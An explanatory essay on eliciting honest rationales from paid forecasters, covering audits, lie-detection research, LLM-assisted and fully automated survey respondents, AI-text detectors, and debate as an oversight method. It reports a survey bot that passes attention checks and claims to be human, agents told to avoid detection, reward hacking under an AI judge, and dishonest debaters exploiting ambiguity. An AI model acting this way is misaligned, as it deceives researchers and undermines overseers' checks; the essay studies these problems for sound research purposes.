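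He may not be free to withhold the pay either. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied how online survey participants use language models, and paid everyone, including any they suspected. Their five-minute survey paid $1.25, so a $50 fine would have been 40 times what people earned. They note that Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, has complex rules about when researchers may reject an answer. Such rules protect participants from researchers who would use their work without paying, but Xu and Malkin think the rules also discourage researchers from reporting misconduct.

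A payer who employs the same people repeatedly can threaten them with larger losses. He could hold back their earnings until the end of the project, so that someone with 20 rationales at $5 each would have $100 at stake. He could also exclude anyone who fails an audit from future work, which amounts to a large fine if that work is valuable. But exclusion works only if people can't come back under another name. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell worker IDs for Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks.

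### What an auditor can check

Cited sources are the easiest part of a rationale to check. An auditor can find out whether a source exists and supports the claim, but the 2017 launch would pass that check.

Work records can also cast doubt on a rationale. If the platform logged her forecast of 0.7 at 10:11 and the forecaster first opened a page about past launches at 10:14, her claim to have started from the launch record looks doubtful. She may have already known about 2017 and only wanted to confirm the year, so the auditor should ask before fining her. The log might also show that she opened her teammate's forecast just before typing the same number, which would make her failure to mention it in her rationale suspicious.

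A forecaster's notes are good evidence only if she can't backdate them. If she types them into the payer's own form before she enters her forecast, the form can record the time. A file she sends a week later is much weaker evidence.

Once forecasters know that auditors compare times, they can search first and enter the number afterwards. A forecaster might spend a minute reading about past launches, enter the 0.7 she already had in mind, and pass the audit with a false account. The audit does at least make her look something up. But no record can show whether a fact she read changed her mind, or how much weight she gave it. An auditor also cannot check that she had a hunch, or that a friend in the diplomatic service told her something in conversation.

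Search histories also contain a lot of private information unrelated to the work. A form that records only what happens on its own pages is less intrusive, but it misses anything the writer does on her phone.

### Answers that have to fit together

An auditor can also ask follow-up questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) analysed this idea mathematically in *Complex Questionnaires*. In their model, a decision-maker must rely on what an applicant reports about himself when deciding whether to grant a request. The decision-maker designs a questionnaire and commits in advance to accepting certain sets of answers. Honest applicants tell the truth, while dishonest ones try to work out which answers will be accepted but have a limited ability to understand the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a sufficiently complex questionnaire can almost eliminate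 successful cheating while still giving honest applicants the right decision.

A simplified example shows why complexity helps. The payer could put these three questions to the forecaster at different points in a long form:

1. Did your first instinct favour a launch?
2. Did the first source you read favour a launch?
3. Did that source agree with your first instinct?

In a set of three questions, any two answers are compatible with each other, but together they determine the third. A liar who compares her answers only two at a time will see no contradiction, and her three answers will be inconsistent half the time. With ten such sets on different matters, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering them all consistently.

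Honest people make mistakes too. If they answer each question correctly 98 per cent of the time, only about 55 per cent of them will be consistent on all ten sets. Allowing one inconsistent set raises the share who pass to about 89 per cent, but a liar's chance of passing rises only to about 1 per cent.

These figures depend on how the liar invents her answers. If she imagines a forecaster who really began with the launch record and answers every question as that person would, her answers will fit together. Glazer and Rubinstein's theorem concerns liars who can't work out the rule, and doesn't establish how many real people can't. The questionnaire is most useful when the questions surprise her and she has little time to build a complete story.

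### Evidence from lie detection

Psychologists have tested related ideas by asking people to lie or tell the truth about what they did. The *verifiability approach* predicts that truth-tellers will mention more details that an interviewer could check, such as paying by card or meeting a named person, while liars will avoid such details because a check could expose them. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 results and found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.49 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). *The verifiability approach* (2021), a second meta-analysis, put the difference at 0.42. The two presumably cover many of the same experiments, so their agreement is only modest reassurance.

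A difference of 0.49 is too small to be used for deciding whom to fine. If details follow a bell curve in both groups, about 60 per cent of liars and about 40 per cent of truth-tellers would fall below a pass mark halfway between the averages. With one rationale in ten audited, the fine would have to be about $150. An honest writer would then lose an average of $6 in fines per rationale, more than the $5 she earns.

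Paid rationales are also an unfavourable case for judging honesty by checkable details. The first meta-analysis found a smaller difference between honest and deceptive statements when people had an incentive to appear credible, and a much larger one when the statement was a suspect's alibi, which is not much like a forecaster's reasons. An honest report of a hunch contains no checkable details, so a payer who rewarded such details would favour an invented analysis over it.

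Other cues to lying have similar problems. In *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) cite a difference of 0.55 between truth tellers and liars in the total number of details. They note that practitioners find it impossible to count details during an interview. Details are easy to count in a written rationale, but writers can also easily add more of them.

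Critics doubt that even these modest differences are real. Simulations suggest that a slight preference among journals for positive results could produce the published evidence on cues to lying even if the cues were useless. The most studied cues also tend to have the weakest support. Both 2021 meta-analyses recommend replications, and the first also recommends larger samples.

Unexpected questions look more promising, though the evidence is thin. In a 2009 experiment, Vrij and other colleagues separately interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some had, and the others had prepared a story. The liars' answers matched each other as well as the truth-tellers' did on questions they had anticipated, but not on questions about the layout of the room. Comparing drawings worked best, correctly classifying up to 80 per cent of people. A measure chosen because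 it did best in one experiment usually does worse on new people. The method also needs two people who claim to remember the same event, so an auditor questioning one forecaster could compare her answers only with the platform's records.

### How often paid participants use a language model

The forecaster no longer needs to search. She can paste the question into a chatbot and ask for a rationale that supports 0.7.

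Xu and Malkin tried to measure this in July and August 2025 with a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or running several accounts.

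Earlier estimates fell between these extremes. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a text-summarising task. In another survey that Xu and Malkin cite, 34 per cent of participants said they had used one.

The frequently quoted figure of 45 per cent for LLM-mediated submissions in online research is probably too high. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reported "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45 per cent of submissions. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), reports only that 45 per cent of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. People also do this for reasons other than using an LLM, such as looking up a word.

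A rationale written with a chatbot's help can still be true. For example, a forecaster could type "I had a hunch" and ask the chatbot to improve the grammar. Xu and Malkin describe a study in which Schirra and colleagues interviewed 17 participants and found that people used language models to polish their answers rather than create them. Xu and Malkin could not distinguish polished answers from generated ones, and an auditor would have the same difficulty.

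But when the model supplies the reasons, a grader may well prefer them. On one question in the drone survey, suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words and covered four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. The human answers varied more. A payer who wanted to learn what people thought would have lost that variety and paid more for the AI answers.

### Automated respondents

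A program can also complete the whole survey. Westwood built one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). It reads each question, answers as an invented person of a given age, income and education, and keeps track of its earlier answers. Using OpenAI's o4-mini model, it passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It types its answers one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections. It can also give wrong answers to suit the invented person's education. When asked for the capitals of the US states, it got 95.5 per cent right as a postgraduate and 30 per cent right as someone who had not finished high school.

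Westwood also had the program explain its answers. One persona reported having children but spending no time at their sporting events. The program explained the first answer with "I'm a grandmother age 88 and I had three children", and the second by saying that the children were grown. These explanations are coherent, but they describe a person who doesn't exist. A long questionnaire would do little to expose this program, because the program keeps track of earlier answers better than most people could.

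Whether many paid participants use such programs is a separate question. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help from AI, programs that complete a survey when given a link, and programs that maintain an account on a recruitment platform by themselves. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that a program would also need a believable account history to stay on a platform like Prolific.

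Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that supports them. A detection tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Most of the flagged responses were poor, which suggests that they came from older scripts rather than chatbots, since chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. In an earlier test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With samples this small, either error rate could still be as high as 2.4 per cent.

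Prolific built the tool and paid for the study, and one of Rothschild's co-authors works there. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool, while Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood has not released the program's code. Both complaints are fair, so a payer has little independent evidence to go on. The low rates suggest that in these samples people who asked a chatbot for help were a bigger problem than programs working alone. But Andrew Gordon of Prolific, who led the study, said he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

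### Contractors who write reasoning for AI training

Companies that train language models pay people to write and criticise reasoning, and some of those people have used a language model to do it. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by the magazine *Inc.* into Scale AI, which supplied such work to Google. Internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 contained complaints about contributors submitting gibberish, wrong information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many of these people still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Scale AI disputed the story and said its safeguards removed such work before customers received it.

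Workers have continued to use AI for this work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors on projects for OpenAI, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said that colleagues lost their jobs for using AI "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. These accounts show that some contractors use AI and that some lose their jobs for it, but not how common this is, because nobody has counted those who weren't caught.

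One internal document told reviewers not to use automatic AI detectors because "they are not reliable". It also told them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and never to tell a contractor what had made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Withholding the reasons may keep the clues useful for longer, but it also prevents wrongly suspected contractors from responding to the evidence against them.

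### How well the checks work

The table compares ways a payer might check who wrote a rationale. "Measured errors" covers AI-written text that a check misses and human text that it wrongly flags.

| Check | Measured errors | How writers can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Text detector | One detector flagged 0.4 to 1.1% of web pages from January 2021, depending on the type of site | Reword the text or ask for a plainer style |
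| Human readers | In the drone survey, accepted 11 participants whom the paste records or self-reports implicated and suspected 6 whom they didn't | The same |
| Paste and typing records | Unknown, because nobody knew who had really used AI | Retype the text or disable the recording |
| Prolific's tool for automated respondents | Missed 0 of 125 agents and flagged 0 of 124 people | Unknown, because outsiders can't test it |
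| Spoken answers | No comparable figures | Read the text aloud |
| Live interviews | No comparable figures | Study the text beforehand |

Xu and Malkin cite work by Lebrun and colleagues that called AI-text detectors completely unusable for questionnaires. Newer detectors may raise fewer false alarms. For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran a detector named Open Pangram on almost half a million web pages. It flagged 1.09 per cent of .com pages and 0.41 per cent of .gov pages from January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released, so almost all of those flags must have been false alarms. But a web page usually contains more text than a rationale, and short texts are harder to classify. The figures also don't measure how much AI writing the detector missed.

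Even a small false-alarm rate matters when most writers are honest. Suppose 8 per cent of rationales come from a chatbot and a detector catches 80 per cent of them. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts, about 13 per cent of the writers it flags are innocent, and that share rises to about 42 per cent if it wrongly flags 5 per cent.

An automatic check is cheap enough to run on every rationale, so the payer doesn't need large fines. With an 80 per cent catch rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a penalty of $3.80 cancels a $3 gain, so withholding an $8 payment is more than enough. But the forecaster can avoid this penalty by writing the story about 2017 herself, in which case the payer has stopped her from using a chatbot without making her rationale any more truthful.

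Researchers can also detect AI use by looking for signs that an answer was pasted. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that flags people who paste text or press too few keys for the length of their answer. *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, a trial registered for January 2026, looks for character codes that pasted AI text can leave behind. Neither method catches people who retype a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that participants would bother, because retyping saves no time, but someone who can earn $3 more with a chatbot's 31 words might spend a minute copying them out.

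Blocking copy and paste had mixed results when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants still used AI. About 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, and nearly 14 per cent left no typing record, possibly because they had disabled the recording. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from 8 per cent to zero when participants were politely asked not to use it, though with 50 people in each group this could be chance.

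AI agents that work inside a web browser are sometimes more honest than their users. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three of them to complete the survey. Google's Gemini always refused. Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity's agent often complied, but when asked whether an AI had helped, they answered yes in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Telling them to avoid detection made them complete fewer surveys. A payer therefore loses little by asking whether an AI helped, but Westwood's program, which was instructed to pass as human, always claimed to be human when challenged.

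Human readers can pick up clues that software ignores. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153. Speed is a less useful clue. The reviewers in Cox's article watched for contractors who finished very quickly, but the suspected AI users in the drone survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others.

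Requiring a spoken answer prevents pasting, but the forecaster can still read a chatbot's text aloud. A live interviewer can interrupt her with questions, which leaves her less time to consult a chatbot. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, concerns about AI respondents become "virtually nonexistent" when interviewers meet people face to face. Meeting the forecaster confirms that she is a person, but it doesn't show that her reasons are true. Interviews are also expensive. At a hypothetical $20 each, interviewing one writer in ten would add an average of $2 to the cost of each $5 rationale.

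An interview, like a written account, should come soon after the forecast. A week later, even if a chatbot wrote the rationale, the forecaster can reread it and explain the 2017 launch well.

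## Paying an opponent to find the false step

An auditor on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not he finds a mistake. The payer could instead hire an opponent, who earns a bonus if he convinces a judge that the forecaster's rationale is wrong. The forecaster can reply, and she earns a bonus only if the judge sides with her.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest of this kind for training AI systems. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers have since tried the idea with people as the debaters as well as the judge.

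### Why a lie might be harder to defend

A writer with no opponent can make a false claim and hope nobody checks it. If she has an opponent, she must defend whichever claim he attacks, and her answers have to fit the facts and everything she has already said. An honest writer can do this by looking things up, but a liar may have to invent a second falsehood to protect the first, which gives the opponent something else to attack.

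The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose it has 1,024 steps and one is false. The writer splits it into two halves and claims both are sound, and the opponent picks the half he disputes. The writer then splits that half, and after ten choices only one step is left for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large piece of software, which narrows until the two sides disagree only about which version of a shared library the program uses. A judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

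This works only if the opponent finds the false step and shows it in the space allowed, and the judge recognises it. If each of these happens 80 per cent of the time, given that the one before it has, the judge will reject only 51 per cent of false rationales. The judge will also reject some honest ones, because the opponent earns his bonus for a rejection whether or not the rationale is honest. If the judge upholds 80 per cent of honest rationales and the writer's bonus is $8, she can expect $6.40 from an honest rationale and about $3.90 from a false one. She can expect the full $8 from a false one if the opponent can never find the flaw.

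### When paid arguments didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. For each answer, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three quotations from the story. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since a wrong answer is harder to argue for.

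The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story and earned 40 cents for each correct choice. With the story alone, they were right 63 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to between 72 and 74 per cent. When the judges also saw the arguments, they were right 68 to 72 per cent of the time, so the writers' evidence helped but their reasoning did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

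Neither writer had to answer the other, which might explain the result. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore paid professional writers to attack the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot, now had up to five minutes. They were right 74.8 per cent of the time when they saw the story and quotations, and 72.2 per cent when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often, and the arguments still made no clear difference.

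### When debate beat a single adviser

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with questions from the same collection. Its 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Two debaters who could read the story each defended one answer before a judge who could not. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge could ask questions, continue or stop.

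In the other format, *consultancy*, the judge dealt with a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 on both sides | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
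| GPT-4 alone | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they chose. Judges who heard two people argue averaged −0.89. Those with one human adviser averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50–50 at the start, partly because of the deductions for extra rounds.

An opponent helped most when the adviser was hiding something. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. When a session with one human adviser ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser in 52 per cent of cases. An opponent who has read the same story can quote that evidence. In debates, the honest debater had missed useful evidence in 46 per cent of the mistakes, and the judge had stopped after one round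 in 25 per cent.

The advantage of debate is uncertain. With about 25 mistakes in each human format, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Michael and colleagues also began the debates in February 2023 but didn't add the single adviser until June, and the set of debaters changed in between. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, and the main incentive to win was a place on a leaderboard, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would argue for a large bonus.

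Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues did not. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater could never be sure that a lie would go unanswered. Their judges could ask questions, and had to rely on the debaters because they had no story to skim.

The two teams also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone. Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one adviser who was often lying, and had no group of judges who saw only the quotations. Their debates may therefore have helped mainly because an opponent brought out quotations that the other side would have left out. This explanation would fit both sets of results.

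The opponent also has to be about as good as the writer. Courts in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom rely on opposing lawyers to bring out the evidence, and Michael and colleagues list the familiar complaints that the more skilful advocate has an advantage and that American prosecutors usually have more money than the defence. A payer who hires a cheap opponent to face an experienced forecaster would create the same imbalance. The choice of judge matters too, as the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they decided.

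### Workers who argue for their own answers

These debaters had to defend whatever answer they were given, but two systems for paid online work let people argue for answers they had chosen themselves. In *MicroTalk*, by Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, some workers justified their answers, and others reconsidered theirs after reading a justification from someone who disagreed. In *Cicero*, by Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), workers who disagreed discussed the question live.

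Chen and colleagues report that live discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points when workers judged whether a sentence supported a claim, compared with 6.8 for MicroTalk's approach. On a task based on the word game Codenames, which has many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent. A worker in a live discussion can respond to the particular reason that misled someone, which a justification written in advance may miss.

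These results are encouraging for a payer who wants correct answers. They provide less evidence about exposing lies, because workers who choose their own answers have little reason to defend something they don't believe.

### Evasion and shifting definitions

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a tougher test from late 2019. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time on physics puzzles that the debaters understood and the judges did not. In one puzzle, a piece of ice containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the judges had to decide what happens to the water level when the ice melts. Early debates in free text were unreliable, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them.

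One problem was that dishonest debaters could evade questions. When the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice's density varied, for example, the dishonest one claimed not to understand and asked a question instead. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Barnes and colleagues responded by limiting each round to one disputed claim from the previous round and letting the last round decide the debate.

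Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous words. One argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow, because the air had also been taking up room. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't change. The debater could switch to whichever meaning answered the objection. The honest debater struggled to explain the switch in 250 characters to a judge who was new to the subject.

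Their remedy was to cross-examine the debater as she was when she made the claim, before she knew how her opponent would attack it. A computer program can save a copy of itself for this purpose. Since a person can't, Barnes and Christiano suggest in *Debate update* using a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that claim. The teammate answers for the debater, which gives the debater a reason to leave clear notes about what she means.

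An opponent could likewise question the forecaster who writes that "historical precedent pointed the same way", asking which launches she counted and over what period before she knew which answer would help her. This would make her argument more precise, but a teammate asked whether she had thought of those launches before entering her forecast of 0.7 could only repeat her notes.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

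A dishonest debater can also build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument* and found no fix for it.

Large numbers are a simple example. A quick test can show that a number has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can claim that there are no factors below some point and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to know which, and for a large enough number nobody can, so he has to guess. In the argument with 1,024 steps, ten guesses would lead him to the false step once in 1,024 debates. In the rest, the judge would check a true step and side with the liar.

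This also happened in ordinary language. Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about how far two pipes would squirt water. She was confident that the distances had to be equal if no energy was lost, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she couldn't find the mistake in an argument that used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to conclude that one pipe would squirt further.

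A judge can't reject every long argument whose steps nobody has fully checked, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge also can't identify a dishonest argument by whether it differs from how the debater reached the belief, because honest debaters often have to give such arguments too. An expert may know the answer through intuition built up over many examples, but has to construct an explicit argument for a layperson.

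Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story, but they could not have settled a dispute over a chain of physical reasoning with a single quotation. A rationale about North Korea probably falls in between, since an opponent can look up past launches but not what a government intends.

### Letting the opponent state his doubts

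Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a format in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. One side, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks the argument into a few smaller claims.
2. The other side, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process until a claim is simple enough for a human judge.

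The prover gains when a later round, or the judge, shows that she was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and she gains more if the error was large. Suppose her argument has ten steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In the older format, the opponent has to choose one step, and nine times out of ten he will choose a true one. Here the estimator can give each step a 90 per cent chance of being true and still say that the argument as a whole fails. The prover will probably pick a true step, but his estimate for it was only 10 points too low, so she gains little. If she hides the flaw among ten more steps in the next round, his error there will be about one point.

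An estimator can also use small doubts to undermine a sound argument. If all ten steps have to be true and he gives each a 95 per cent chance, the conclusion may look only 60 per cent likely, although none of his estimates is far off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise an honest prover a win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps can't greatly affect its conclusion. If 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, critics could overturn any 14 of those findings and a majority of the studies would still support the drug. A proof that depends on every line is much less stable. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

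The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller question correctly. If she can, and her argument is stable, she can win whatever the estimator does. A dishonest prover loses on average to a suitable estimator, even if her argument is unstable. In a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

The theorem is less useful for people than for software. It shows that a good estimator exists by building one that consults the prover's own strategy many times, and the work grows very quickly with the number of claims in each round. Nobody can question a human forecaster thousands of times about one rationale. A payer could still let opponents state doubts as probabilities instead of making them name a single false step.

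### Tests with language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models as prover and estimator. The models did not learn their roles. The prover's smaller claims drifted away from the original question, and the estimator was right only about 60 per cent of the time, with no upward trend. Guan and Hou blame the training process more than the models' size, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The arguments were also short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test the format on the problem it is meant to solve.

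Ordinary debate has done better in recent work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained a single model to earn high scores from an AI judge on mathematics problems. Its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate each other reduced this problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat a single adviser on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This fits the requirement that the judge be able to recognise a flaw once someone points it out.

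### Which false rationales an opponent can catch

An opponent makes it risky to use a reason that is false or doesn't support the conclusion. The forecaster's reason, the 2017 launch, has neither fault, so her opponent has no false step to find. He could argue that one past launch is weak evidence, but that wouldn't show she hadn't relied on it, since he could say the same to someone who had.

An honest account of a hunch is much easier to attack, because the opponent only has to say that a feeling isn't evidence. Suppose the judge would uphold the honest account 30 per cent of the time and the 2017 story 80 per cent of the time. With an $8 bonus, the forecaster expects $2.40 from the truth and $6.40 from the story. She gains $4 by inventing a reason, compared with $3 when a grader marked her work. Even people with the right answer can feel this pressure. In at least one of Michael and colleagues'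 debates, the debater with the correct answer lied because it seemed the best way to win.

Opponents are better at catching omissions, but only when they can find the missing facts themselves. If the forecaster leaves out a recent missile test that counts against her forecast, her opponent will mention it, but if she doesn't say that she copied a teammate's forecast, he will probably never know. Even if he does, he gains by raising it only if the judge thinks copying weakens her argument.

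A rationalisation is no easier for the opponent to catch than a deliberate lie, because the argument is just as sound.

The payer could change the question and reward the opponent for showing that the launch was not her reason. The opponent would then need evidence about her, such as when she opened the page, and would be working as an auditor paid on commission.

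## Separating the reasons from what the writer stands to gain

The forecaster could gain $4 by inventing a reason when an opponent was trying to discredit her. The payer can instead try to remove that gain, so that she earns the same whatever reasons she gives.

The simplest way to separate the two is to pay a flat fee for any rationale, so that even a weak dislike of lying is enough to keep a writer honest. The payer can still reward accurate forecasts separately, as long as the text doesn't affect the score.

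A fee is flat only if nothing else depends on the text. If the organisers invite back the writers who impress them, a polished rationale might make the forecaster five percentage points more likely to get 20 more questions at $5 each. That is worth $5 to her, more than she gained from a grader. The organisers could avoid this by inviting writers back at random, or based on their forecasting accuracy, and telling everyone so beforehand. Removing names from the rationales would make the promise easier to believe.

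One drawback of anonymity is that the writer has less of a reputation for honesty to protect. But the forecaster probably worries more about looking foolish for admitting to a hunch, and anonymity removes that worry.

### Experts who know which side hired them

Even when the fee is the same for every answer, people may favour whoever pays them. In American trials, the prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether this affects the experts' judgement by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about who had hired them (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013).

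Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the experts received free training in two tools for assessing offenders and came back three weeks later to score case files for $100 each. A retired lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same three main files, all from real cases.

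One tool was the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy with a maximum score of 40. On all three files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. The effect was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99R, which leaves less to the expert's judgement than the PCL-R, while a written rationale leaves far more to judgement than either tool.

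The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time.

The experts earned the same whatever scores they gave, although some may have hoped that the lawyer would hire them again. The experiment can't separate the effect of that hope from the effect of feeling part of a team. It also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the scores shifted on one side or both.

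Many of the experts probably didn't know they were favouring a side. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, people in public-sector jobs named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. If the experts believed they were impartial, paying them more to be honest would not have helped.

Murrie and colleagues measured only scores, but Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, also looked at reasons. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of an ambiguous child sexual abuse case. A letter told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Participants rated how likely the allegations were to be true and listed the evidence they found most compelling. The evidence score in the table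 runs from −1, if all the evidence a participant listed counted against the allegations, to +1, if all of it supported them.

| Who had hired the participant | Average credibility rating, out of 100 | Average evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| The alleged victim's lawyer | 27 | −0.69 |
| The court | 28 | −0.75 |
| The defence | 20 | −0.88 |

The evidence scores differed significantly between participants working for the defence and those working for the victim's lawyer (p = 0.047), while the ratings did not (p = 0.060). Both p-values are close to the usual 0.05 threshold, so the results don't show that allegiance affects people's reasons more than their verdicts. The letters also argued each side's case, so participants may have been responding to those arguments and not to who employed them. Half the participants had to compare the evidence against three rival explanations in a grid, a method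 from intelligence analysis, but this made no significant difference.

### Court-appointed experts

Otzipka and Volbert's results only weakly support having the court hire experts to avoid the bias that hiring by one side may cause. The court's experts fell between the other two groups in the evidence they cited, but did not differ significantly from either. They also rated the case about 13 points harder on a 100-point scale than the defence's experts did, perhaps because their letter set out both sides. Giving experts a balanced briefing may therefore matter as much as having a neutral party hire them.

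Court appointment also can't remove the opinions that experts already hold. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whose requests they would accept in a capital case. Either side or the court could hire 140 of them, 42 would refuse everyone, 18 would work for the defence (some of them also for the court) but not the prosecution, and six would work only for the court. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, the 140 who would work for anyone averaged 3.3, the 42 who would refuse everyone averaged 2.7, and the 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution averaged 2.0.

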